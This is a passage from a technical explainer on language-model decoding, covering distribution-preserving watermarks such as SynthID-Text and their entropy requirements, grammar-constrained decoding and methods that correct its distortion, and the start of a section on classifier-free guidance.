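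For a full vocabulary, a common choice is exponential minimum sampling, a close relative of the Gumbel trick, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed for watermarking. The key gives every token x its own random number ξ(x) between 0 and 1, and the decoder writes the token with the smallest value of −ln ξ(x) / p(x). Dividing by p(x) ensures that each token is chosen with probability p(x). *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) shows that a simple score separates marked from unmarked text by 1 − p(x) for the chosen token x. On average that is 1 − Σ p(x)², the quantity that also governs a weak green list, and it is 0.5 for the even split and 0.02 for the uneven one. In the paper's experiments, detection needed two to three times fewer tokens with this sampler than with one based on the inverse transform, which extends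 the method of the A and B example to many tokens.

### How much entropy a whole response needs

These watermarks leave the output distribution unchanged when averaged over keys, but a fixed key can still make the output repeat. If the key supplies the same numbers for every response, the model gives the same answer each time someone repeats a prompt. Many schemes therefore derive the numbers from both the key and the preceding tokens, but those tokens can repeat too. Kuditipudi and colleagues asked Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model, for various lists while seeding each token from the one before. The same comma or line break separated the items, so the token after each separator was chosen with the same numbers, and the lists degenerated into repetition.

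Christ and colleagues aim for a watermark that nobody without the key can detect, even by sending the model many prompts of their own choice. Their decoder starts each response with ordinary randomness. After each token, it adds −log₂ p to a running total, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Once the total reaches λ bits, a security parameter that an operator raises to make failures rarer, the opening words are very unlikely to recur. The decoder then uses those words and the key to seed the pseudorandom numbers that choose the remaining tokens. The detector tries every possible opening as the seed.

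This running total is the empirical entropy of a response, which measures how unlikely the model was to write that exact response. For a response of L binary digits, Christ and colleagues prove near-certain detection once its empirical entropy reaches about 5.8·λ·√L bits. The square root again comes from the random variation in the score. The constants in the proof are very conservative, so guaranteeing a false-positive rate below 1% would take roughly 190,000 digits, or 11,000 tokens at 17 digits each, even if every digit were a fair coin toss.

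A slower scheme in the same paper avoids the square-root dependence on length, so about 6λ bits of empirical entropy are enough for a response of any length. It generates complete responses until the keyed hash of one begins with b zeros. For a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it must generate about a thousand responses for each one it delivers. A practical scheme can therefore need far more entropy than the theoretical minimum.

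A response can be watermarked only if it has enough entropy itself, even when the model's average entropy over responses is high. Christ and colleagues give the example of a model that almost always stops immediately and occasionally writes a very long random string. Its average entropy can be arbitrarily high, but nearly all its responses are empty and so cannot carry a watermark.

They also prove that no undetectable scheme can mark responses of low empirical entropy. If a scheme marks a noticeable fraction of the responses with at most t bits of empirical entropy, an outsider can detect the watermark with a number of queries exponential in t. This is because a detector with few false alarms flags any given text under very few keys, so under a typical key it flags hardly any of the model's likely answers. To produce flagged answers regularly, the model must favor those few, and someone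 who asks the same question often enough can count the answers and notice.

### The lower bound on detection errors

Kuditipudi and colleagues give a bound that applies even if nobody tries to expose the watermark. They define a text's watermark potential α as the average, over its tokens, of one minus the probability of the token the model wrote. It is zero for a deterministic model and approaches 1 at high entropy. Their lower bound on the false-positive rate plus the miss rate has an adjustable constant. With one choice of it, the sum of the two rates is at least the average of

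4^(−mα)

over texts of m tokens, counting only those in which every token had a probability of at least one half. For twenty 99/1 steps the bound is 0.62. Flagging texts at random gives a sum of 1, so a detector could do only a little better than that.

Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that the bound is not tight, and a short calculation gives a sharper one. The two error rates of the best detector that knows key k add up to the overlap between q_k and p, which is the sum, over all whole texts, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The smaller of two probabilities is never less than their product, and q_k averages to p over the keys, so the average overlap is at least Σ p(text)². This is the probability that the model writes the same text twice. For twenty 99/1 steps, this lower bound is 0.67, and the ideal detector in the table's last column achieves it.

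In the experiments, the exponential-sampling watermark was reliably detectable at a 1% significance level from 35 tokens of news continuations by OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, two base models (models without instruction tuning), even after random edits to 40–50% of the tokens. Alpaca-7B's answers to ordinary instructions had a median length of about 100 tokens, but only about a quarter were detectable at that level. The average watermark potential per token was 0.67 for OPT-1.3B, 0.59 for LLaMA-7B and 0.28 for Alpaca-7B.

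The green list with a bias of 2 did slightly worse than the distribution-preserving watermark on the base models but clearly better on Alpaca-7B. Kuditipudi and colleagues attribute most of the difference on Alpaca-7B to the green list's distortion of the output distribution, since the biased responses had noticeably higher potential than the model's normal ones. A green list can therefore add some of the uncertainty that it needs to embed the watermark, but this risks making the text worse.

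### Surviving edits with one bit per token

People edit text they copy, so a watermark needs redundancy to survive. Christ and Gunn's *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) adds redundancy by hiding a codeword in the text. The codeword is a string of bits that looks random but can still be recognised after many of them have changed. The decoder correlates its output with the codeword as far as the model's probabilities allow.

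Chao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models with Error Correcting Codes*, built a practical watermark on a similar principle. They write every token as 16 to 18 binary digits and sample the digits one after another. A digit that is 1 with probability q matches its codeword digit with probability 1 − |½ − q|, so a digit equally likely to be 0 or 1 always matches, while one with a 99% chance of being 1 matches 51% of the time. On the Llama-3-8B base model, with ten writing prompts and a threshold of one false alarm in a million, the method detected 34.4% of 30-token texts, compared with 14.9% for a green list with a bias of 2. At 150 tokens the green list detected more, 85.8% compared with 80.4%. Replacing the error-correcting code with plain copying lowered the method's detection rates by only about four percentage points.

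Splitting tokens into digits makes the entropy requirement harder to meet. If a token has one bit of entropy, that bit is spread over about 17 digits, so most of the digits are nearly certain. Earlier schemes needed entropy that grew with the logarithm of the vocabulary size to guarantee that the watermark would survive edits. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) reduces this requirement to one bit per token in a constant fraction of the tokens, whatever the vocabulary size.

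Their decoder works on whole tokens. A secret hash function assigns each token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1, and the decoder draws two candidates from the model's distribution. If their hashes differ, it outputs the one whose hash matches the next codeword digit. Otherwise it picks one at random. A token with one bit of empirical entropy had a probability of at most one half, so a second draw differs from it at least half the time, and when the tokens differ, their hashes differ half the time. The decoder can therefore choose the right digit in at least a quarter of cases. In the rest, the digit matches by chance half the time, so the overall match rate is at least 5/8.

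If a fraction δ of the tokens has at least one bit of entropy, the error rate is about ½ − δ/8. Suitable codes can still recognise a long enough codeword when nearly half its digits are wrong. The scheme also survives random substitutions of up to nearly half the tokens, if a standard cryptographic problem is as hard as researchers believe. Surviving random deletions requires a further assumption, either that the embedding errors behave like random noise or that a stronger code exists. Mazor and colleagues consider the noise assumption unrealistic for ordinary language.

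The "constant fraction" condition applies to very long texts. In a text of 99/1 steps, the rare 1% of tokens have 6.6 bits each, so the text technically qualifies with δ = 0.01. But the required length grows roughly with 1/δ², so this text would have to be about 2,500 times as long as one in which half the tokens qualify. If the watermark doesn't need to survive edits, the original scheme of Christ and colleagues works with less than one bit per token, though it needs a long unbroken stretch of the model's text.

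### How the tournament in SynthID-Text works

SynthID-Text also chooses between candidates drawn from the model. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the method, which they developed at Google DeepMind and call tournament sampling. The secret key and the last four tokens together give every token in the vocabulary a random score of 0 or 1 for each of several layers. In an example with three layers, the decoder draws 2³ = 8 candidates from the next-token distribution, repeats included. Suppose it draws "quiet" four times, "calm" twice and "silent" twice, and the scores are these:

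| Word | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| quiet | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| calm | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| silent | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The candidates meet in random pairs, and the higher score wins:

1. In layer 1, "calm" beats "quiet", "silent" beats another "quiet", and two copies of "quiet" meet, so one goes through. The last pair, "calm" and "silent", is tied, and a random draw favours "calm".
2. In layer 2, "silent" beats "calm", and "quiet" beats the other "calm".
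3. In layer 3, "silent" beats "quiet", and the decoder writes "silent".

The winner's scores average 1, compared with 0.5 for a word chosen without the key. A detector with the key recomputes the scores and averages them over all the text's tokens and all tournament layers. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) describes the method as influencing the choice among equally likely words, but it only requires that more than one word have a substantial probability. When one word has a 99% probability and another has 1%, all eight candidates are identical 92% of the time, and the tournament then has no effect.

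The effect of one layer has a simple formula. Let ḡ be the total probability of tokens with score 1. Working through the possible pairs shows that a token x with score g(x) wins with probability

q(x) = p(x)·(1 + g(x) − ḡ).

Over random scores, g(x) and ḡ have the same average, so q averages to p and the layer preserves the distribution. The layer raises the average score by ḡ(1 − ḡ), which is the variance of the score. This relation is exact, whereas in the first section the variance gave the response to a small push.

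Averaged over keys, the gain is (1 − Σ p(x)²)/4. *More Haste, Less Speed* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same result as the share of tokens with score 1, which is 3/4 − Σ p(x)²/4. This share is 62.5% for an even two-way choice and 50.5% for a 99/1 split. The 62.5% is the same as the 5/8 of Mazor and colleagues, whose decoder also uses a random bit to choose between two candidates.

Dathathri and colleagues state that if the model almost always returns the same response to a prompt, the tournament cannot select higher-scoring tokens. This often happens with factual questions. When asked for the capital of France, the model can vary its phrasing somewhat but has almost no freedom in naming the city, and a watermark that changed the city would make the answer false.

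### The test on Gemini

To test the effect on quality, Google sent a random fraction of live Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the normal one, and compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Over roughly 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Both differences favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant. In a smaller study, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers from Gemma 7B-IT, an open Google model, to 3,000 questions. They showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

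Users who rate responses with a thumbs up or down are self-selected, and their ratings would miss subtle errors. But the result is expected mathematically, since each response on its own has the model's original distribution. Dathathri and colleagues skip the watermark wherever the same four tokens have already occurred in a response, which prevents the repetition that Kuditipudi and colleagues saw. The guarantee covers only one response at a time, and several responses to the same prompt vary somewhat less than they would without a watermark. The guarantee can be extended to many responses, but this can weaken detection.

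The live test measured quality. Dathathri and colleagues tested detection separately on open models, where SynthID-Text outperformed Gumbel sampling on texts of the same length. Its advantage was largest at low temperatures, when entropy is low. They also describe a version with more than two competitors in each match, which gives a stronger signal but no longer preserves the output distribution.

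### Each layer uses up entropy

More layers yield more evidence per token, and Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30. The returns diminish, because each layer passes a more certain distribution to the next. For an even choice between two tokens, the formula above gives these averages:

| Layer | Entropy before the layer (bits) | Share of tokens with score 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 62.5% |
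| 2 | 0.91 | 60.9% |
| 3 | 0.82 | 59.7% |

The drop in entropy across a layer equals the information about the key that the layer adds. The layers share one bit of entropy, so whatever an early layer uses is unavailable to later ones. Chen and colleagues prove that, on average, both columns can only fall for SynthID-Text and for two other distribution-preserving watermarks that stack layers in the same way.

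They then deliberately weakened each layer by having it pass on a mixture of 80% watermarked and 20% unchanged distribution, instead of the fully watermarked one. The mixture still preserves the model's probabilities on average. The next table shows the effect for ENS-MCMark, one of the other two schemes, on 250-token texts from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It gives the percentage of marked texts detected at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

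| Layers | Full strength | 80% strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.6 | 77.1 |
| 2 | 91.1 | 87.8 |
| 3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| 4 | 92.4 | 93.6 |
| 5 | 91.8 | 93.7 |

A single weak layer is clearly harder to detect than a single full-strength layer, but with three or more layers the weak version is easier to detect. At full strength, adding a fifth layer lowers detection. SynthID-Text behaves similarly on Mistral-7B. Going from 25 to 30 layers reduced detection from 85.5% to 83.2% at full strength but raised it from 85.3% to 87.4% at 80% strength.

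An extra layer can make detection worse because the detector gives all layers equal weight. A late layer with hardly any signal adds as much random variation to the total as the first layer does, much as near-certain tokens diluted the count of green tokens. Weaker layers spread the same entropy more evenly, which gives a modest but useful improvement. With 150-token texts and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, SynthID-Text's detection rate rose from 75.1% to 79.7% on the Llama model and from 73.1% to 78.8% on Mistral-7B. Chen and colleagues tested only models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, and they didn't try adjusting the strength to the entropy of each token.

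### A threshold of 200 tokens

The European Union's Code of Practice of June 2026 requires watermarks on free-form text above 200 tokens. A minimum length makes sense, since no watermark can provide much evidence in a sentence or two. But the strength of the evidence depends on both length and entropy per token, and entropy can vary widely among texts of 200 tokens.

Kuditipudi and colleagues found that detection became reliable for Alpaca-7B's answers once the total watermark potential (the average per token times the number of tokens) exceeded about 60. This figure is only a rough guide for other texts, since it comes from one experiment with 2023 models, but the differences between texts are large.

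| Text | Potential per token | Total at 200 tokens | Tokens needed to reach 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News continuations, OPT-1.3B | 0.67 | 134 | 90 |
| News continuations, LLaMA-7B | 0.59 | 118 | 102 |
| Answers to instructions, Alpaca-7B | 0.28 | 56 | 214 |
| A 99/1 split at every step | 0.02 | 4 | 3,030 |

By this measure, 200 tokens is more than enough for the base models and about right for the average Alpaca-7B answer, though many individual answers of that length would still fall short. It is far too short for near-certain text. The limit in the last row applies to detectors that work without the prompt. A detector with the prompt and the exact probabilities could in principle find a watermark in 200 tokens of 99/1 steps, since the model would write the same text twice only about 2% of the time. If the model recites a well-known poem and gives each correct token a probability of 99.99%,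 it would repeat the same 200 tokens about 96% of the time, and a provider could not add a usefully detectable watermark without altering the poem.

An entropy threshold would match the evidence better, and a provider could compute one with little compute. The decoder of Christ and colleagues already keeps a running total of each token's surprise. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) predicts entropy before a response exists by sampling four unmarked 100-token responses to the prompt and adding up the average next-token entropy at each position. A provider could use either number to state which of its responses carry a detectable mark.

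As a legal rule, however, an entropy threshold would be harder to enforce than a length threshold. Anyone with the tokenizer can count tokens, but checking the entropy of a response requires the model, the prompt and the sampling settings. The provider also controls settings that affect entropy. It could lower the temperature, for example, to bring a response below the threshold without making it shorter.

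## JSON and grammar constraints, which forbid every invalid token

Unlike a watermark, which can favour any tokens, a format dictates which ones may appear. If a program expects JSON, a text format that software uses to exchange data, one missing quotation mark can make the whole output unreadable. Asking for JSON in the prompt usually works, but constrained decoding guarantees it by checking tokens against the format's grammar before the decoder picks one.

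At each step, a parser works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text. Masking sets the probability of every other token to zero. Renormalising then divides the surviving probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again. That total is the feasible mass α, the probability that the model itself gave to the allowed tokens:

q(x) = p(x) / α if x is allowed, and 0 otherwise.

Every allowed token becomes 1/α times as likely. The logarithm in the KL divergence is therefore the same for all of them, and the cost of the step is simply

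KL(q‖p) = log₂(1/α) bits.

When the allowed tokens hold a fraction α of the model's probability, masking the rest gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the model's own is log₂(1/α) bits. That is 1 bit when α is one half and about 10 bits when α is one in a thousand. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) points out that no other distribution over the allowed tokens is closer to the model's own. Over a whole text, the divergence is the sum of log₂(1/α) over all steps, averaged over the texts that the masked decoder writes.

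### Why entropy does not set the price

The next table compares four steps. In the first two the format allows only an opening brace.

| Next-token distribution | Entropy (bits) | Feasible mass | Cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "{" 99%, "The" 1% | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| "The" 99%, "{" 1% | 0.08 | 0.01 | 6.64 |
| Eight names at 1/8 each, all allowed | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Eight names at 1/8 each, one allowed | 3 | 0.125 | 3 |

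The first two steps have identical entropy, but the JSON rule changes the model's distribution over 400 times as much when nearly all the probability is on "The" as when it is on "{". High entropy doesn't necessarily mean a large change either, since the step with eight possible names is unaffected if the grammar accepts them all.

At a low-entropy step, the KL divergence of the masked distribution from the model's original one is either very small or large, depending on whether the grammar allows the most likely token. If it does, the feasible mass is at least that token's probability, p₁, so the divergence is close to zero. If it doesn't, the feasible mass is at most 1 − p₁, which is at most half the entropy H by the inequality in the first section. The divergence is then at least log₂(2/H), or 4.6 bits when H is 0.08. A mask takes full effect even at such a step, unlike a watermark's modest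 bias, and the divergence grows with the model's certainty in the forbidden token.

Formats create many such steps because they require particular symbols at particular places. In an example from Reddy and colleagues, a model would start its answer in prose without the constraint, so the feasible mass of the first JSON symbols is near zero.

### How masking distorts the choice among valid texts

If a fraction a of the model's unconstrained texts are valid, any decoder that guarantees valid output must have a KL divergence of at least log₂(1/a) bits from the model's unconstrained distribution. A decoder achieves this minimum if it drops the invalid texts and keeps the valid ones in their original proportions. Masking often diverges more, because it checks only whether a text can still become valid and ignores how likely that is.

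Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, illustrate this with five-digit binary strings. A grammar accepts 00000 and every string that starts with 1, so 17 of the 32 strings are valid. The model gives all 32 the same probability, so each valid string should have probability 1/17 under the constraint.

Masking produces a different distribution. Both digits are legal at the first step, so the decoder writes 0 half the time. After that only 0 is legal, so the mask forces four more zeros. The string 00000 therefore has probability 1/2 instead of 1/17, and the other 16 strings share the remaining half. The smallest KL divergence from the unconstrained model that guarantees a valid string is log₂(32/17), or 0.91 bits. Masking's divergence is 2 bits, the average of 0 bits for strings that start with 1 and 4 bits for 00000.

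In general, a masked decoder writes a valid text with probability

p(text) / (α₁ · α₂ · … · α_T),

so the texts that gain most are those that pass through steps where the model wanted to write something illegal. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, show that the problem is worst where entropy is low. Suppose a text has two tokens, each A or B, and only AA is forbidden. Half of all texts start with A, and the mask turns every one of them into AB. This happens even if the model gives B a probability of only 0.0001 after A, in which case AB should make up about one valid text in ten thousand.

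In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same thing in code. They asked a model for the function that computes the rank of a matrix in PyTorch 2.0, a machine-learning library. The model gave a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which this version no longer has, 19.21% to the correct `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20% to `matrix_power`, an unrelated function. The mask can't forbid the token "matrix", because several legal names begin with it. After "matrix_", the model puts 99.59% on "rank", but the mask forbids it. The decoder has to choose from the remaining 0.41%, which raises the probability of `matrix_power` to 57.70%.

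### What it costs to correct the distortion

The ideal correction multiplies each allowed token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing from there without a mask, would produce a valid text. In the binary example, that chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, so the first step changes from an even split to 1/17 and 16/17. This is the whole-text tilt of the first section, with validity as the reward and an unlimited push. Calculating the chance exactly requires summing over every possible continuation, so practical methods either estimate it or find it by trial and error.

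Rejection sampling is the simplest exact method. The decoder samples whole texts from the model without a mask until one is valid. If 1% of tokens introduce an error, a valid text of 200 tokens takes 7.5 attempts on average. At 5%, it takes about 28,500 attempts.

Kanghee Park and colleagues introduced grammar-aligned decoding in 2024. Their algorithm, ASAp, subtracts the probability of each invalid text from all the prefixes that led to it, so the same failure can't recur. As Melcer and colleagues describe it, the decoder then starts again from the beginning. This works well if a few errors account for most of the invalid probability, but the algorithm has to find errors one at a time if there are many different ones. When Melcer and colleagues had Mistral-7B write texts without a given vowel, ASAp needed an average of 321 model calls per token of output, and it often reached the limit of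 2,000 calls after only a few words.

The paper's own method, approximately aligned decoding, backs up only part of the way. After an error, it compares each token's probability before and after the update, keeps the token with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and cuts the text at the first token that fails this test. One error rarely changes the distribution much, so most of the text survives. The result is approximate because the decoder makes this comparison only after an error. On the vowel task, the method needed 4.2 calls per token, and human raters gave its texts an average of 4.52 out of 5, compared with 4.68 for texts that ignored the rule. Plain masking scored 3.56, partly because it produced misspelled words that satisfied the rule, as in "computionl modeles".

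The gains are smaller where errors are rare. Melcer and colleagues also used a mask to stop StarCoder2-15B, a code model, from calling functions that don't exist. The decoding methods gave different programs on a fifth of the problems. On those problems, 22.1% of programs passed the tests with masking, 25.9% with approximate alignment and 26.1% with ASAp. Over the whole benchmark, approximate alignment and ASAp both raised the pass rate from 30.8% to 31.6%. Approximate alignment used 8% more model calls than unconstrained decoding, and ASAp used 56% more.

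AdapTrack also backs up, but it reconsiders earlier choices at every step. In the binary example, once the decoder has written 0, the grammar forbids a 1 at the next step. This lowers the estimated chance of a valid ending after 0 to one half, and the proper share of 0 at the first step drops from 1/2 to 1/3. The decoder so far has chosen 0 half the time, so it keeps the 0 with probability 2/3 and otherwise switches to 1. Over the next three steps the share falls to 1/5, 1/9 and then 1/17, the correct value. In the PyTorch example, the share of "matrix" falls from 60.46% to 0.55% as soon as the mask forbids "rank", so the decoder almost always goes back and tries another name.

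Li and colleagues prove that the proportions are correct among the texts the decoder has explored. It assumes that everything in an unexplored branch is valid. They tested the method on 1,000 real files from GitHub that call old functions of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B named the right function in 21.7% of cases without a mask, 35.6% with one and 49.3% with AdapTrack. On a synthetic version of the task, AdapTrack made on average 20% more model calls than masking when the old names were still valid, and 60% more when they had changed.

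Özgü and colleagues avoid backtracking. For each grammar, they train a small model on 1,000 unconstrained outputs to predict whether a text will be valid, given the parser's current state and the candidate token. The decoder adds the logarithm of this prediction to the token's logit. On 14 small grammars for logical formulas, the correction reduced the average KL divergence between the ideal distribution and the decoder's from 0.16 to 0.04. Generating a text took 2.5 seconds, compared with 3.0 for plain masking, presumably because the decoder produced fewer long, roundabout texts. ASAp took 16.6 seconds and, with a limit of 100 samples per grammar, ended further from the ideal than masking did. The correction was less reliable on four database queries, and plain masking was closest to the ideal on one of them. Özgü and colleagues didn't measure whether the outputs were correct, so their results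 show only that the decoder matches the model's relative probabilities for valid texts more closely.

### Masks that forbid valid text

The formula for a masked text's probability divides by the feasible masses, which are never greater than 1, so masking can't make a valid text less likely. With the same prompt and sampling settings, a mask that forbids only tokens that would make the text invalid therefore can't lower the average score on a test that accepts only valid, correct outputs. The distortion limits how much the mask gains, because the decoder turns many texts that would have been invalid into valid but wrong ones.

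Some masks also forbid valid text, which can introduce errors. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested a mask that enforces TypeScript's type rules but rejects some legal code, such as calls to functions defined later in the program. In one case, the model was about to call `isPalindrome`, which it would have defined later. The mask blocked the name after "is", and the decoder wrote `isNaN`, an existing function that checks for something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers.

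The mask would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote without it. Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of HumanEval problems without the mask and 72.3% with it. Correcting the distortion can recover only part of such a loss, because backtracking cannot reach a program that the mask forbids. In tests by Li and colleagues, who used the same type rules with some bugs fixed, StarCoder2-7B solved 56.7% of MBPP problems without a mask, 52.1% with it and 54.4% with AdapTrack.

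Biagiola and colleagues then took a simpler language, the configuration format TOML, which a grammar can describe completely, and removed features from the grammar one at a time. The table shows the percentage of documents that matched the reference exactly.

| Model | No mask | Complete grammar | No space allowed before "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3 | 48.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
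| Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5 | 62.5 | 1.9 |

The complete grammar never hurts, as the argument above predicts, and it helps the smallest model most because that model makes the most syntax errors. The space before the equals sign in TOML is optional and has no meaning, but when it was forbidden, the decoder ran out of time or tokens in 97% of the largest model's attempts. Forbidding comments had no such effect. This fits the feasible-mass account, in which a mask does more harm the more often the model would write what it forbids, however trivial that is.

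A mask can also forbid the model's usual way of dividing a valid text into tokens. Many vocabularies contain a token that combines a space with a quotation mark, which a grammar treats as two symbols. A naive mask that accepts only one symbol at a time rejects the combined token and forces an unusual split. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2024) measured the effect on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with answers in JSON. Mistral 7B solved 41.5% without a mask, 30.8% with a naive one and 41.8% with a mask that allowed tokens to span several symbols.

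### Whether formats harm reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) raised the broader worry that format restrictions may reduce a language model's performance. Reddy and colleagues report that this study, a 2024 article by Castillo and a 2025 paper by Schall and De Melo found losses of 10–30% under strict formats. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' result suggests that badly built masks could explain some of this loss, but later papers disagree about the rest.

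In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open-weight models and four commercial ones with JSON, XML, LaTeX and Markdown. For the open models, asking for a format in the prompt caused most of the loss in accuracy, before any mask was applied. Most recent closed models lost little or no accuracy.

Reddy and colleagues blame the mask. They compared three conditions on MATH500, a set of 500 harder maths problems, and counted correct answers.

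| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt asks for JSON | Prompt asks for JSON, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 |

The request lowers the score by at most about 5 points, and the mask lowers it by a further 9 to 28. But the middle column counts correct answers whether or not the output is valid JSON, so a model could ignore the request and reason in ordinary prose. Reddy and colleagues' main experiment also includes a strict score for prompting without a mask, which counts only answers that are both correct and valid. On this score, the 7B model gets 40.4%, slightly less than the 43.6% it gets with the mask. Across all six models, the score with the mask ranges from 0.4 points below to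 3.4 points above the strict score for prompting alone. Much of the loss in the last column may therefore come from writing in the format at all, which the mask makes unavoidable. That would bring the result closer to that of *The Format Tax*, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) suggests that a format hurts accuracy when it leaves too little room to work out the answer. On hard maths problems, GPT-4o-mini fell by 26 points, to 34%, when the instructions asked for an elaborate JSON structure. It scored 10% when the interface forced it to answer through a function call, because it then wrote the call's arguments without reasoning first. GPT-4o lost 12.2 points with JSON and 13.2 with XML, and the weaker Haiku lost 36.2 and 30.0, so the particular syntax seems to matter less than the burden of following any format. When the models reasoned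 freely and applied the format afterwards, Haiku recovered 80% of its loss and GPT-4o-mini 87%.

The studies explain the lost accuracy differently but support the same remedy. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick also recovered most of that accuracy, either by reformatting an unconstrained answer in a second pass or by letting the model think at length before it answered.

### Drafting first and constraining afterwards

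Reddy and colleagues turn this remedy into a method that they call Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding. It has two steps:

1. A model writes a draft with no constraint, reasoning in whatever form it likes.
2. The same model, or another one, reads the question and the draft and writes the final answer under the mask.

The grammar allows the same tokens as before, but the model's probabilities now also depend on the draft. Because the draft already contains the solution, the model is more likely to open a brace and fill in the fields, so the feasible mass is higher before the mask applies. Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81 and a format that has room only for the answer. Without a draft, the masked model wrote 27, the intermediate value of 2x − 1, but with a draft it wrote the correct answer, 14.

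Reddy and colleagues compared the method with masking alone on GSM8K, MATH500, a set of problems whose answers are formulas, and a set of logic puzzles. On GSM8K, strict accuracy rose from 15.2% to 39.0% for the 1B model and from 86.4% to 95.2% for the 14B model. Drafting beat masking for every model on every dataset. They report that the average rose from 32.9% to 43.5%, although their individual results average 44.0%. The next table gives the MATH500 scores, with feasible masses from a separate run on the same problems.

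| Model | Feasible mass, mask only | Feasible mass, with draft | Strict accuracy, mask only | Strict accuracy, with draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.46 | 0.82 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.67 | 0.78 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.92 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.88 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.79 | 0.87 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

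The draft raises both feasible mass and accuracy for every model, but the feasible mass probably doesn't explain the accuracy. Across individual drafts, the two correlate at 0.71. Reddy and colleagues state that models with larger gains in feasible mass also have larger gains in accuracy, but their figures show the opposite. In the run that measured both, the 1B and 8B models had the largest increases in feasible mass and the smallest in accuracy, 6 points each. The 1.5B model gained almost 20 points in accuracy with a much smaller increase in feasible mass. Feasible mass is also a mediocre guide for choosing among drafts. With five drafts per problem, picking the one with the highest feasible mass gave the 3B model 47.0% accuracy, compared with 50.0% for a majority vote.

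The reasoning in the draft probably matters more. When Reddy and colleagues limited drafts to 256 tokens, the 8B model scored 29.2%, barely above the 28.6% it scored with masking alone. Raising the limit to 2,048 tokens increased its score to 35.0%. The extra tokens can't fully explain the benefit of drafting, because with 900 total tokens for each method, the 1B model scored 15.8% with a draft and 6.4% without.

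One experiment suggests that the mask itself lowers accuracy. A 1.5B version of DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 63.2% of MATH500 with no required format. When it reasoned freely and the mask applied only to its final answer, it solved 51.2%. When an ordinary Qwen model of the same size read R1's reasoning and wrote the formatted answer, the score was 62.6%. Because the model writing the answer changed along with the method, the comparison can't separate the effect of the mask from R1's skill at writing JSON.

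In practice, the draft's accuracy also limits the accuracy of the final answer. In the four models that Reddy and colleagues checked, the second step preserved between 73% and 84% of correct drafts and turned a wrong draft into a right answer at most 3.3% of the time. The 7B model's drafts were correct on 71.4% of the problems, but only 52.8% of its final answers were both correct and valid. The second step adds little time when a server handles many problems at once. The 7B model took 1.78 minutes for the whole set, compared with 1.57 minutes for masking alone.

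Training can raise the probability of valid answers without a second pass. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) samples outputs under the mask and rewards each one for its probability under the original model without the mask, and for how well that model can reconstruct the input from it. Across three tasks and three sizes of Llama model, this raised scores by an average of 9.8 points over greedy decoding with a mask, and generation afterwards takes no more compute than before. Biagiola and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-32B to write programs that their incomplete TypeScript mask accepts. The model's HumanEval score under the mask rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, but the retrained model scored 82.0% without the mask.

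## Classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the effect of the prompt

Writing a draft first improves a formatted answer by giving the model more context. Classifier-free guidance also uses context, by running the model twice at every step, once with the prompt and once without it, and amplifying the difference between the two predictions. The name comes from image generation, where an earlier method used a separate classifier to steer an image towards its description, and a later one achieved the same effect with the image model itself.

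Let p be the next-token distribution with the prompt and p₀ the one without it. Both runs see the text written so far. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, brought the method to ordinary language models with the formula

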